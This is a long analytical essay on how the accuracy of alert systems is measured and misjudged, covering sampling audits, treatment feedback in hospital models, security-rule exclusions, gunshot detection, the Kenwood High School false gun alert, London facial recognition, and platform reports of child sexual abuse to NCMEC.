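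This is stratified sampling, in which a team divides cases into groups, samples each group at its own rate and weights the results accordingly. It works least well for the group with low scores. Suppose the team also checks 100 of the 988,991 cases in that group each day. Even if it found no threats for a year, the detector could still be missing about 80 a day, nine times the number of true alerts. If the team skips the group altogether, it will never find out if the detector gives low scores to every threat containing a new code word.

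Pinterest's system gives every item some chance of selection, roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, and corrects for the unequal chances in the estimate. For the same number of labels, it found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues also simulated a risk score that had become much worse at identifying violations. The estimates stayed accurate on average, but their margins of error grew by up to 63%.

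Pinterest can do this because a language model labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy, and people check a sample of its labels. The system estimates how much harmful content users see. It could also estimate a detector's sensitivity if the team recorded whether the detector had flagged each violation in the sample. User reports are a poor substitute, since they correlated only weakly with the sampled estimates.

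The gains elsewhere vary widely. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined grouping with score-based sampling to estimate how often classifiers were wrong. With 100 labels from a set of handwritten digits, their method cut the estimate's average squared error by a factor of about nine compared with random sampling. On credit data, where the classifier was wrong 19% of the time, the factor was only 1.4. The lowest error rate in their tests was 0.44%, more than 4,000 times the rate of missed events in the running example.

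### When a successful response makes an alert look false

Even a complete audit can count correct alerts as false if people act on them. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors see the alert and give fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure stays out of the dangerous range. The records then show an alert with no event, just as they would for a false alert.

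Suppose such a model raises alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and misses another 10 who deteriorate. If doctors prevent 30 of the 40 cases, the records show 10 true alerts and 10 misses. Precision appears to be 10% instead of 40%, and sensitivity 50% instead of 80%. If doctors prevented all 40, both would appear to be zero, and the hospital might switch off a model that was working well.

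Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose estimating how many events the extra treatment prevented and adding them back to the count. In the example, this would restore the missing 30. In their simulations, when alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% too low and measured precision about 65% too low, although the model hadn't changed. The correction brought both close to their true values. But it requires a record of who received treatment and a good estimate of how well the treatment works, and that estimate is difficult to get if doctors choose patients for unrecorded reasons.

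A hospital could instead withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients and see what happens to them. Ansari and colleagues point out the ethical objection that patients without alerts may come to harm once doctors have begun to rely on the system. Withholding alerts about a suspected gun or a planned attack would be very hard to defend.

Planned attacks are also too rare to estimate reliably how many a police visit prevents. If officers visit someone whom a chatbot company has reported and no attack follows, they may have prevented one or there may never have been a plan. Expert judgement can partly make up for not knowing the outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates predictions about neurological patients separately for cases with a certain outcome and cases in which experts have to guess what would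 have happened. Police could do something similar by recording whether they found a weapon, a written plan or nothing. Without this evidence, an agency could claim every false alert as a prevented attack.

The opposite error makes a harmful model look accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that refuses a form of life support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Some patients who could have benefited then die, which seems to confirm the prediction. If the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, the model may predict even lower survival for similar patients.

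### When dismissals become training data

Dismissals are tempting to use as labels because reviewers already produce hundreds of them a day. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, trained classifiers on 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts at a Taiwanese hospital. The best one predicted whether the doctor would accept or reject the alert, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94. They suggest hiding or softening the alerts that a doctor is likely to reject, and emailing the doctor a weekly report of all of them.

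But the classifier predicts what the doctor will do, and the doctor may be wrong. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* used medical records to judge alerts from another medication system. Only 7.3% of the alerts were appropriate, and doctors responded inappropriately to 6% of all alerts. Nearly two-thirds of these errors involved appropriate alerts. These figures imply that doctors mishandled about half of the appropriate alerts but only about 2% of the inappropriate ones. Their responses would therefore be unreliable labels for appropriate alerts, even though they would be correct for most alerts overall.

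A classifier retrained on a tired team's dismissals can learn the team's mistakes. Suppose reviewers in the running example habitually dismiss threats written in a certain slang, which account for 402 of the 1,009 daily alerts, including 2 of the 9 true ones. After the team retrains the classifier on its dismissals, the slang alerts stop and sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%. But reviewers still confirm 7 alerts a day, now out of 607, so measured precision rises from 0.7% to 1.2%. In the team's records, the update appears to have removed 402 false alerts and no true ones. Reviewers will also no longer see any slang alerts that could reveal the mistake.

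Chen and colleagues tested their system on alerts from a large company's security centre. They acknowledge that their labels are the analysts' daily decisions, not a universal truth. The system repeatedly rewrites a language model's instructions for closing alerts, and accepts a new version only if the model would have escalated every alert in a set of 100 that analysts escalated. On later alerts, the model caught everything analysts had escalated in three of four categories, but only 81% in the fourth. One of the three had only five such alerts, and catching all five is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 45%.

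They also recommend checking samples of the alerts that the model closes. In the slang example, showing reviewers a random 5% of the suppressed alerts would add about 20 alerts a day and include a true one about every ten days. The reviewers would have to investigate these properly, because dismissing them out of habit would confirm the original mistake.

Comparing reviewers is another check. If a team assigns alerts at random and one reviewer investigates twice as many as another, the extra investigations show what the other reviewer is dismissing. This can't help with cases that everyone dismisses. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that such cases never enter the labelled data, so a model can only extrapolate to them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) says that statistical corrections also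 fail when reviewers act on information they don't record.

### How long security exclusions last

Security teams also suppress alerts by hand, by adding exclusions to rules. To count those in SigmaHQ's rules, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran compared successive versions of each rule across 8,234 revisions. They counted a revision as a new exclusion if it added exceptions without widening what the rule looked for. One of them checked a sample by hand and confirmed 48 of the 58 apparent exclusions that could be judged. The true number of additions is therefore probably nearer 1,360 than the reported 1,642. The count of withdrawn exclusions may contain similar errors, so the ratio of about five additions to one withdrawal may still be largely correct.

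Of 1,584 exclusions tracked from the day a maintainer added them, maintainers had removed only 203 by April 2026. An estimated 90% lasted at least a year. About three-quarters of the removals came within the first year, and hardly any came after the second.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because analysts usually review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would prompt a review. They did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the only ones covering an attack technique as on rules with alternatives. However, only 71 exclusions were on rules without alternatives, too few to rule out a modest difference.

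One rule flags programs that load a Windows component used by backup software, and by ransomware just before it encrypts files. In October 2022 a maintainer exempted every program in the Program Files folders and asked users, in a comment, to replace this with exemptions for the specific programs they run. The original exemption was still there three and a half years later.

The study covers changes to rules, not what happened on real networks, so it does not show that any exclusion caused a missed attack. Some long-lasting exclusions may be correct, and organisations can change the public rules before using them. But Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite an experiment in which researchers evaded nearly half of a set of widely used rules on a real company network, so gaps in rules can be exploited. They recommend giving exclusions a review date and starting with the 12% of file-path exclusions that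 are both broad and easy for an attacker to satisfy.

### What an outcome record needs

Ndichu and colleagues found no formal, auditable way of adjusting security detectors based on confirmed outcomes that didn't risk gradually suppressing too many alerts. Any such process would need records from several people, because no one person sees a case from beginning to end.

| What to record | Who can supply it |
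|---|---|
| Score, threshold, software version and the material the detector assessed | Whoever runs the detector |
| Whether the case came from an alert or an audit, and its chance of selection | Whoever runs the detector |
| Decision, reason, evidence examined and time taken | Reviewer |
| Action taken and what it revealed | Police officer, nurse or engineer |
| Later outcome, its date and how it came to light | Investigators, courts, hospitals or victims |

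The record should distinguish alerts "confirmed harmless" from those "closed without a finding", and correct alerts that needed no action from false ones. It should also have a category for events that someone may have prevented, with the evidence for that judgement. Staff should be able to add a later outcome without overwriting the original decision, since the reviewer may have decided sensibly on the information available at the time.

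A shared case number would let an officer report a result to the company that raised the alert without sending the whole investigation file. Police may still be unable to share the result while a case is open, and the company may have deleted the original material by the time they can. Police and the company therefore need to agree in advance on what to keep and for how long.

Keeping good records also takes time. An extra 30 seconds on each of the 1,009 daily alerts would take more than eight hours a day, or one reviewer's entire shift. A team could record most alerts with a short code and complete the full record for every confirmed event and a random sample of the rest.

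## Police alerts from alarms, microphones and cameras

Burglar alarms gave police a base-rate problem decades before anyone connected a classifier to a camera. In *False Burglar Alarms* (2007), a guide for the US Department of Justice, Sampson estimated that 94% to 98% of alarm calls were false. American police answered about 36 million alarm calls in 2002, and a false one typically took two officers about 20 minutes. If 95% were false, the false calls took about 23 million officer-hours, a year's work for more than 11,000 officers.

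People cause most of these alarms, rather than broken equipment. Owners mistype their codes, leave a window open or forget to tell a cleaner about the system. The sensor correctly detects movement, but the person moving is hardly ever a burglar. Owners pay little of the cost of a police visit, so they have little reason to be careful. Many American cities now charge for repeated false alarms.

### Verification before dispatch

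Some police forces go further and attend only if the alarm company supplies evidence that the alarm is probably real, such as video, sound from inside the building or a report from a guard or witness. This policy is called verified response. British police use a similar rule for most monitored alarms. They generally want a second detector to go off as well, and they stop responding to alarms at premises with repeated false calls.

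Salt Lake City adopted verified response in December 2000, and its police reported about 90% fewer alarm responses in the first nine months. They also reported reaching other urgent calls faster. Seattle introduced a similar rule in October 2024. Its emergency call centre had received about 13,000 alarm calls in 2023, and fewer than 4% led to an arrest or a crime report.

The effect on burglary is much harder to establish. Salt Lake City's police did not attribute any rise in burglary to the policy, but the alarm industry has long argued that burglars benefit when police don't respond. Dallas introduced verified response for businesses in 2006 and dropped it the next year after complaints about break-ins. The evidence from both cities compares burglary before and after the policy, but burglary also changes for other reasons.

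Any effect of verification on burglary may be too small to see in city-wide figures. Suppose a city has 8,000 alarm calls a year, 3% of them real, and police arrive in time to catch the burglar in one real case out of ten. If police stopped responding to these calls, they would make 24 fewer arrests a year. That matters to the victims, but it would hardly show among several thousand burglaries. So although there is good evidence that verification saves police time, the claim that it leads to no extra burglaries is not well supported.

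### Gunshot detection

Gunshot detection systems use microphones on rooftops and lamp posts. Software locates a bang by comparing when it reached several microphones, and a classifier labels it as a gunshot or not. With ShotSpotter, the best-known system, company staff also listen to the recording before they alert the police. The company, now called SoundThinking, says this usually takes less than a minute.

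In *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, which is 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of the 41,830 that had a recorded result. The Inspector General concluded that the data did not show the system to be effective at developing evidence of gun crime, and criticised the department's record-keeping.

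The New York City Comptroller's 2024 audit of the same technology separated the outcomes more clearly. In June 2023, the city's police responded to 940 alerts.

| Result of the police response | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% |

Officers spent about 427 hours on the alerts that they did not confirm, or about 31 minutes each, even if only one officer attended.

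### Why finding no evidence does not mean nobody fired

Police usually confirm gunfire by finding a victim, a witness, a bullet hole or a spent cartridge case, but they can fail to find evidence of real gunfire. Revolvers don't eject their cases when fired, and cases from other guns can land inside a car or roll into a drain, or the gunman may pick them up. The system's estimate of the location can also be off by some distance, and officers often search in the dark. Fireworks leave no cartridge cases either, so an unconfirmed alert could have come from gunfire or a firework.

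New York's precision that month could therefore have been anywhere from 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, to 95%, if every one was true. The company usually met the 90% accuracy target in its contract with the city because unconfirmed alerts did not count as errors. SoundThinking gave a similar reply to the Chicago report, saying that the Inspector General had not questioned the system's accuracy, which an audit paid for by the company had put at 97%. That audit relied on police customers to report mistakes, so any alert that nobody complained about counted as correct.

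If the claimed accuracy is right, dividing the confirmed share of alerts by it gives the share of real shootings for which police found evidence. If 90% of the New York alerts were real gunfire and police confirmed 13%, they found evidence of about one real shooting in seven. With Chicago's 9.1% and a claimed accuracy of 97%, the figure is about one in 11. Rates this low are possible, especially for shots fired into the air. An auditor could check them against how often police find evidence after several people independently call to report shots. If police found it in half of those cases, the claimed accuracy would be hard to believe.

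Piza and colleagues, in *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence in Kansas City and Chicago* (2024), compared areas that had the microphones with similar areas that did not. Police collected more ballistic evidence with the system, but the researchers found no reliable fall in shootings and no improvement in the share of cases solved. The alerts could nonetheless have been accurate, since police may arrive quickly at a real shooting and still be too late.

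The alerts also compete with other calls for police time. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (2024), Topper and Ferrazares studied Chicago, where police districts adopted ShotSpotter at different times. Using those differences in timing, they estimated that officers reached the most urgent emergency calls nearly two minutes later on average after adoption. A city that judges gunshot alerts only by how fast police answer them would miss this delay. Chicago stopped using the system in September 2024.

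### Kenwood High School, minute by minute

The false gun alert at Kenwood High School on 20 October 2025 is much better documented than most. The times in the table come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except for the marked ones, which come from the students' later legal complaint as reported in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. No court has ruled on the complaint's allegations.

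| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6:30 p.m. | Taki Allen, 16, and three friends wait for a lift home after football practice (complaint) |
| Shortly before 7:04 | The software flags an object in Allen's hand with a 90% confidence rating, and Omnilert's monitoring staff approve the alert (complaint) |
| 7:04 | The alert goes out to school and police staff |
| 7:05–7:06 | Three safety officials, one of them a police sergeant, review the image and cancel the alert |
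| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:21 | A dispatcher sends officers (complaint) |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen told reporters that about eight police cars pulled up. He says in The Independent's *Cops handcuff student after AI tool mistook his bag of Doritos* that officers walked towards him with guns, made him kneel, and then handcuffed and searched him. The complaint says officers handcuffed all four students. Police found no weapon.

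The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal opened a link in the text message, watched the video and enlarged the image on her phone. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that someone zooming in like this could overlook the text message cancelling the alert. According to the investigators, she noticed the cancellation only after police had told her that they had cleared the school grounds. The students' lawyer, however, says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that she overrode the cancellation. The dispute matters legally because overriding the cancellation would require her to have known about it.

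### The classifier's mistake

The Inspector General found that the software responded to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified object at about hip level. An Omnilert spokesperson instead blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, according to The Baltimore Banner. The company declined to release the image, but police had shown it to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips.

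An alert in the district with a 90% confidence rating is probably less than 90% likely to show a gun. Fewer than 1% of the district's alerts have required a call to the police. Some of the others may have shown guns that officers were entitled to carry, but probably not enough to make 90% of alerts with that rating correct. Anyone who reads the rating as the chance of a gun could easily take a false alert too seriously.

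Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed the image before the district did, and a company spokesperson told the Baltimore Banner that it showed "what appeared to be a firearm". The district's staff then rejected it within two minutes, so the human check that failed at Kenwood was the company's. One case isn't enough to tell how often the company's staff make this mistake.

Omnilert argues that doubtful images should go to reviewers because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. That is a reasonable argument for a low threshold, provided no one acts on an alert until a reviewer has judged it. The software can also miss guns. In January 2025 it failed to detect the pistol that a student used to kill a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville. The school district said the cameras did not have a good enough view.

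The students' lawyer says that Baltimore County gets 12 false positives a day. The Inspector General counted 9,500 cameras, so each would produce a false positive about once every 790 days. That is a very low rate for a single camera, but the district would still receive more than 4,000 false alerts a year.

### The failure of communication

The district's safety staff had cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the principal reported it and 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. Ten of the alert's fifteen recipients worked for the police, and according to the complaint, all fifteen were automatically sent the cancellation. Yet the officers were responding to a report of a "suspicious person with a weapon", which could have come from an eyewitness who had just seen a gun. The report left out that the source was a camera and that police and school staff had already dismissed the alert.

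According to the complaint, the responding officers had the picture but did not examine it before drawing their guns. Even if they had looked, a small image on a phone would have been poor grounds for ignoring a report of an armed person at a school. A dispatcher with access to the alert's current status could have resolved the question before the officers left.

The complaint also quotes remarks that suggest some officers already distrusted the system. *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*, in The New Republic, reports that one officer told the students that "AI is not the best" and another swore about "Omnilerts". If the quotations are accurate, this distrust did not make the officers' response more relaxed. Habituation may slow a nurse's response to a monitor, but officers have a strong reason to stay on guard because they could be shot if they wrongly ignore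 a gun alert.

Better communication would have prevented this accident despite the mistaken detection. The software could withhold an alert from principals and patrol officers until a reviewer validates it. It could also replace a cancelled image with a notice, so that nobody could use the old link to screenshot and share the image. Better detection would also make such accidents rarer, because there would be fewer false alerts to mishandle.

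### Reviews, a lawsuit and another search

The district's own response was mostly training. It promised reminders that most staff get the alerts only for information, and told administrators to take any concerns to senior safety or school officials. School police officers would be reminded what to do after hours. The Inspector General also recommended training senior staff and police twice a year, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.

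The investigators could not verify the original training because the district supplied no attendance records. More training is therefore an uncertain remedy, since nobody can tell whether the original training was poor or some people never received it. Changing what happens to a cancelled image would protect students even if a principal forgot the procedure.

On 7 November 2025, two days after a staff safety meeting, the system reported a possible gun at Parkville High School in the same county. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267*, students moved to a supervised area while police searched the school and found no weapon. If staff followed the district's procedure, the reviewers must have validated the alert, so both they and the classifier would have been wrong.

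The four Kenwood students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the district and the county (Eberhart, 2026, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*). The complaint says that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). The students want damages and an order stopping use of the technology until the district improves its training and procedures.

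Omnilert has apologised but says that reviewers did their job and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The district told reporters it still uses the system in all its schools, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

### The question of bias at Kenwood

The Inspector General concluded that the software had shown no bias, because it analyzes moving objects and does not use race or gender. That does not rule out bias, because a classifier can make more mistakes about one group without using race as an input, for instance if dark objects are harder to distinguish against dark skin in poor light. Testing for this would require comparing false alerts for people with different skin tones, allowing for how often each group appears on camera, which can't be done with a single incident.

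Bias could also affect how people respond to an alert. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. His question would remain even if the classifier were unbiased or were retrained to remove bias.

### Live facial recognition in London

London's use of live facial recognition shows that a system can search for rare events without producing mostly false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2025) covers September 2024 to September 2025.

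| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned | about 3,147,000 |
| Alerts | 2,077 |
| False alerts | 10 |
| Arrests | 962 |

Of the 2,077 alerts, 2,067 were true, a precision of 99.5%. Only about one face in 1,500 was correctly matched to the watchlist, but false alerts were about 200 times rarer, at about one face in 315,000.

A high threshold explains much of this. Mansfield (2023) tested the software for the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. With a threshold of 0.60 and a watchlist of 10,000 people, it falsely matched about 1 passer-by in 6,000. At that rate, 3.1 million faces would produce about 520 false alerts, and about 80% of all alerts would be correct. The force uses a stricter threshold of 0.64. But a stricter threshold also misses more wanted people, and the annual figures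 do not include those who walked past unrecognised.

The system compares each face with everyone on the watchlist, so a longer list produces more false matches. In Mansfield's tests, cutting the list from 10,000 people to 1,000 reduced the false match rate about tenfold, to 1 in 60,000 faces. But a shorter list also has fewer people to find, so shortening it improves precision only if the people likely to pass the cameras stay on it.

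The British Transport Police's trial at London stations produced one false alert and no true ones from 330,000 scans. At the Metropolitan Police's rate, that many scans would have produced around 217 true alerts. Chance can't explain such a large gap, so the watchlist, the locations or the software's ability to recognise people must have been very different from the Met's. Big Brother Watch's *Zero success despite extortionate facial recognition rollout* reports that the trial cost over £320,000.

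Officers' checks do not improve the 99.5% figure, because the ten false alerts include those that officers rejected. Because of the checks, only six of the ten led to conversations. The checks also settle most alerts quickly, which is usually not possible with gunshot detection. An officer can generally establish someone's identity within minutes, so few alerts have to stay "unconfirmed".

True alerts don't always lead to an arrest. The 962 arrests were 46% of the alerts. Police also use the cameras to find people such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may stop just to check that they are complying with court conditions. At Manchester's Caribbean Carnival in August 2026, 34 alerts led to 11 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition*. Most of the other alerts were for sex offenders or people police believed carried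 knives, and one identified a missing child.

### Unequal errors and objections to the measure

Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts concerned Black people. If the software made mistakes about everyone equally often and 30% of the faces scanned belonged to Black people, eight or more of ten false alerts would concern Black people less than 0.2% of the time. If half the faces belonged to Black people, this would happen about 5% of the time. To judge whether the software makes more mistakes about Black people, the force would need to know the ethnic mix of the faces scanned, not just that of London's population.

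Mansfield found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at thresholds of 0.60 or higher, but significantly more false matches for Black people at lower thresholds. So the threshold affects fairness as well as the number of alerts, and if a force lowers it to catch more suspects, most of the added false matches may fall on one group. Mansfield's result applies only to the software version and volunteers tested, and a test with very few false matches has little power to detect a difference.

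Critics object that the force's headline rate, false alerts per face scanned, makes almost any system look good, and they prefer other denominators. The *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) examined six trials that produced 42 matches. Officers could confirm only eight of these (19%) as correct. They stopped 22 people, and 14 of them were the wrong person. The rise from 19% to today's 99.5% is a real improvement, but a rate per face would have hidden how bad the earlier system was.

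The objection that police scan millions of people whom they don't suspect of anything is about what police should be allowed to do, so even a precision of 99.5% does not answer it. The force plans to extend cameras fixed to street furniture to the West End and Soho after a six-month trial in Croydon. More than 470,000 people passed the Croydon cameras, and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is one arrest for about every 2,700 people scanned. Big Brother Watch wants the force to stop until Parliament has legislated.

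Officers may also stop questioning alerts that are nearly always right. Britain's Information Commissioner, who enforces data-protection law, audited the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system and rated it "reasonable" overall. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the audit made 11 recommendations about live use. The audit also found that the force did not refresh officers' training or officially record who had completed it. These training gaps are serious because the system depends on officers questioning the rare wrong match.

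### The harm of one false alert

Across these systems, precision is almost unrelated to harm. Baltimore's city school system, which is separate from the county's, uses walk-through Evolv scanners in 27 high schools. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that about 30% of 14,000 daily entries trigger an alert, nearly all because of items such as laptops and drink containers. That would be about 756,000 alerts over a 180-day school year. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in part of the next.

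| System | Share of alerts confirmed | Usual result of a false alert |
|---|---|---|
| Burglar alarms, US | 2% to 6% | Officers check an empty building |
| Gunshot detection, New York, June 2023 | 13% | Officers search a street for a gunman |
| Gun-detecting cameras, Baltimore County | Unknown; under 1% needed police | Staff look at a picture |
| Walk-through scanners, Baltimore City | Almost none | Staff check a bag |
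| Live facial recognition, London | 99.5% | An officer compares faces or asks for identification |

The scanners have by far the lowest precision of any system in the table with a known figure, but each false alert delays a student by perhaps a minute. They may find so few weapons because they deter students from bringing them, as school officials suggest, because few students had weapons to begin with, or because the scanners miss them. The US Federal Trade Commission has alleged that Evolv's scanners failed to detect weapons in several schools.

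The usual result of a false alert is also a poor guide to the worst one. Most false alerts from Baltimore County's cameras take up a few minutes of staff time, but one at Kenwood led officers to point guns at children. The complaint quotes an officer telling the students afterwards, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem". In January 2024, a Chicago officer responding to a gunshot alert shot at and missed a boy who had been setting off fireworks.

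Police rarely shoot an innocent person when responding to a false alert, so an average cost per false alert can easily leave out such shootings. Chicago had 45,620 alerts without recorded evidence of a gun crime, about 88 a day, and on each one officers had reason to expect someone armed. If 1 in 100,000 of these responses ended with police shooting an innocent person, an invented rate used here for illustration, the city would have one such shooting about every three years. A risk too small to notice in any single response can therefore be substantial across a whole city.

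Facial recognition carries a similar risk when officers don't check its matches. British police also use it retrospectively, comparing a picture from an earlier crime with images they already hold. According to Big Brother Watch, the police inspectorate found that some officers treated the resulting scores as entirely accurate and made no further inquiries. The group says Alvi Choudhury spent nine hours in custody after a wrong match.

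## Platform reports of suspected child sexual abuse

An alert about online child abuse concerns an account, whose owner may live in another country. In the United States, these alerts reach police through the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit that Congress has designated to receive them. Federal law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the enticement of children and child sex trafficking to NCMEC's reporting system, the CyberTipline.

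The duty to report applies only when a company has "actual knowledge" of an apparent crime. Shehan told a Senate subcommittee on NCMEC's behalf that the law does not require companies to look for abuse, or to send timely or substantive information when they find it (*Testimony of Staca Shehan*, 2026). A company can therefore comply with the law by sending a report that police can't use.

### From the company to the police

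NCMEC's staff and software label the reported files, estimate the user's location and pass the report to an agency there. In the United States, this is usually one of the regional Internet Crimes Against Children task forces. The table gives the totals from NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

| 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports received | 21.3 million |
| Reports from the public | about 170,000 |
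| Images, videos and other files from companies | 61.8 million |
| Reports traced to the United States | more than 2 million |
| Reports escalated as urgent | more than 53,000 |

Only about one report in 400 was urgent, so NCMEC also has a base-rate problem. Duplicates make it worse, since only 48% of the reported images and 28% of the videos were unique.

NCMEC sorts reports by whether police can act on them. It calls a report a "referral" if the company supplied enough information, usually user details, the imagery and a possible location. It calls a report "informational" if the company supplied too little, or if the image is viral and many people have already reported it. NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports in 2025. These add up to more than the number of reports received, so we can't treat either figure as a share of the total. The Stanford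 Internet Observatory cites NCMEC's estimate that 49% of reports in 2022 were actionable.

Location is the information most often missing from reports. In 2025, more than 10% of the reports from companies, or over two million, had too little information for NCMEC to tell where the offence took place. An internet provider can often match an IP address to a customer if police know the exact time it was used. But many customers may share one address, in which case police also need the port number to tell their connections apart.

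### Known files and new material

A match with a known file and a classifier's prediction about a new one can look the same in a report. The simplest hashes identify only exact copies, because changing one pixel changes the hash completely. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when an image is cropped or compressed. The software reports a match if the distance between two hashes is below a threshold, so a loose threshold also matches unrelated pictures.

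The list of known files is fairly reliable. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before they share its hash, and by the end of 2025 they had shared 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

Classification is harder, especially for conversations, where the crime may depend on the age of someone who has lied about it. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, uses a classifier to predict when a user who claims to be an adult is a child. Meta (2026) acknowledged in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that police found the resulting reports didn't explain enough to persuade a judge to authorise a search. It has since included more of the conversation in such reports and labelled those in which only the classifier suggests that the user is a minor.

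Yet the less certain alerts can be the most valuable, because a new image may show a child who is still being abused, while a known image may be 20 years old. Shehan describes a report from February 2026 with apparently new images of an infant, which a system that reported only known files would have missed. NCMEC used data embedded in the files to find a possible address in Louisiana, and police identified the child and arrested the offender within five hours of getting the information.

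### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of files from the public web before using them to train AI models, and sent NCMEC 1,098,047 reports of possible abuse material. None was actionable, because none identified a suspect or a location, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). An Amazon spokesperson said in January 2026 that the software compared files with a database of known material at "an over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*, a Bloomberg story, the spokesperson also said the company lacked the details for an actionable report because of how it had obtained the data.

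Amazon (2026) told Grassley in April that human review had found 99.60% of these reports to be false positives. It retracted 1,093,671 reports. Only 4,376 were real, a precision of 0.4%. Before the review, the reports had appeared to be correct matches that were not useful.

"Billions" means at least two billion, so the matching's false-positive rate per file was below about 0.06%, lower than the 0.1% in the running example. False matches still greatly outnumbered confirmed abuse material, which made up at most one file in 450,000.

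The 4,376 confirmed files show that a correct match can be useless to an investigator. NCMEC had received neither the files nor their hashes, so it could not check the matches or ask a website to remove the files. Amazon later gave NCMEC the web addresses it had for confirmed files, which suggests some of the reports could have been useful from the start.

Checking the images first would also have been practical. At ten seconds per image, checking all 1.1 million would have taken about 3,050 hours, or a year and a half of one person's working time. Amazon says that reviewers at its photo-storage service already verify matches before reporting them, and that the service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025.

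The unchecked reports also misled the public. NCMEC's form has a single box marked "Generative AI", and Amazon ticked it. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn recounts how newspapers and politicians took 485,000 AI-related reports from the first half of 2025 as evidence of a surge in AI-generated images. About 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon, which says none involved AI-generated material. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn it had learned of the false positives only a week before the Bloomberg story.

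By the end of the year, the number of AI-related reports had reached 1.5 million. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes only about 7,000 of these to users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material. Another 133,000 were too vague for NCMEC to tell how AI was involved.

### Complaints about Meta's reports

In March 2026, at the trial of New Mexico's case against Meta, state officials testified that many of the company's tips were "trash". *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, blamed federal reporting law for the excess tips. The testimony shows that investigators were frustrated, but it doesn't establish what share of the tips were bad, and both sides were trying to win the case.

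According to The Washington Times (2026), police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because they had too little information to open an investigation. These reports were not necessarily false, since a report without usable details may still concern a real child. It is unclear whether the percentages cover all reports or only those on which police sent back a result. Of the Snapchat reports that police gave feedback on, they rated over 80% unusable, but officers may be more likely to comment on bad reports than on good ones.

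NCMEC's complaints about eight companies, which together sent 81% of its reports in 2025, show how many different faults the word "junk" can cover.

| Company | Reports in 2025 | Faults NCMEC described |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly 11 million | Thin reports of enticement and trafficking; duplicates |
| TikTok | over 3.6 million | Content unrelated to child abuse |
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | No suspect or location |
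| Snapchat | over 752,000 | Too little information about chats |
| Discord | nearly 490,000 | Adult and gory content; missing account details |
| X.AI | over 135,000 | Over 90% unusable at first, for lack of user details |
| Grindr | over 111,000 | Only 4% gave any location |
| Roblox | over 65,000 | Child victims not identified in chats |

A more accurate classifier would help with TikTok's unrelated content but would do nothing for Grindr's missing locations.

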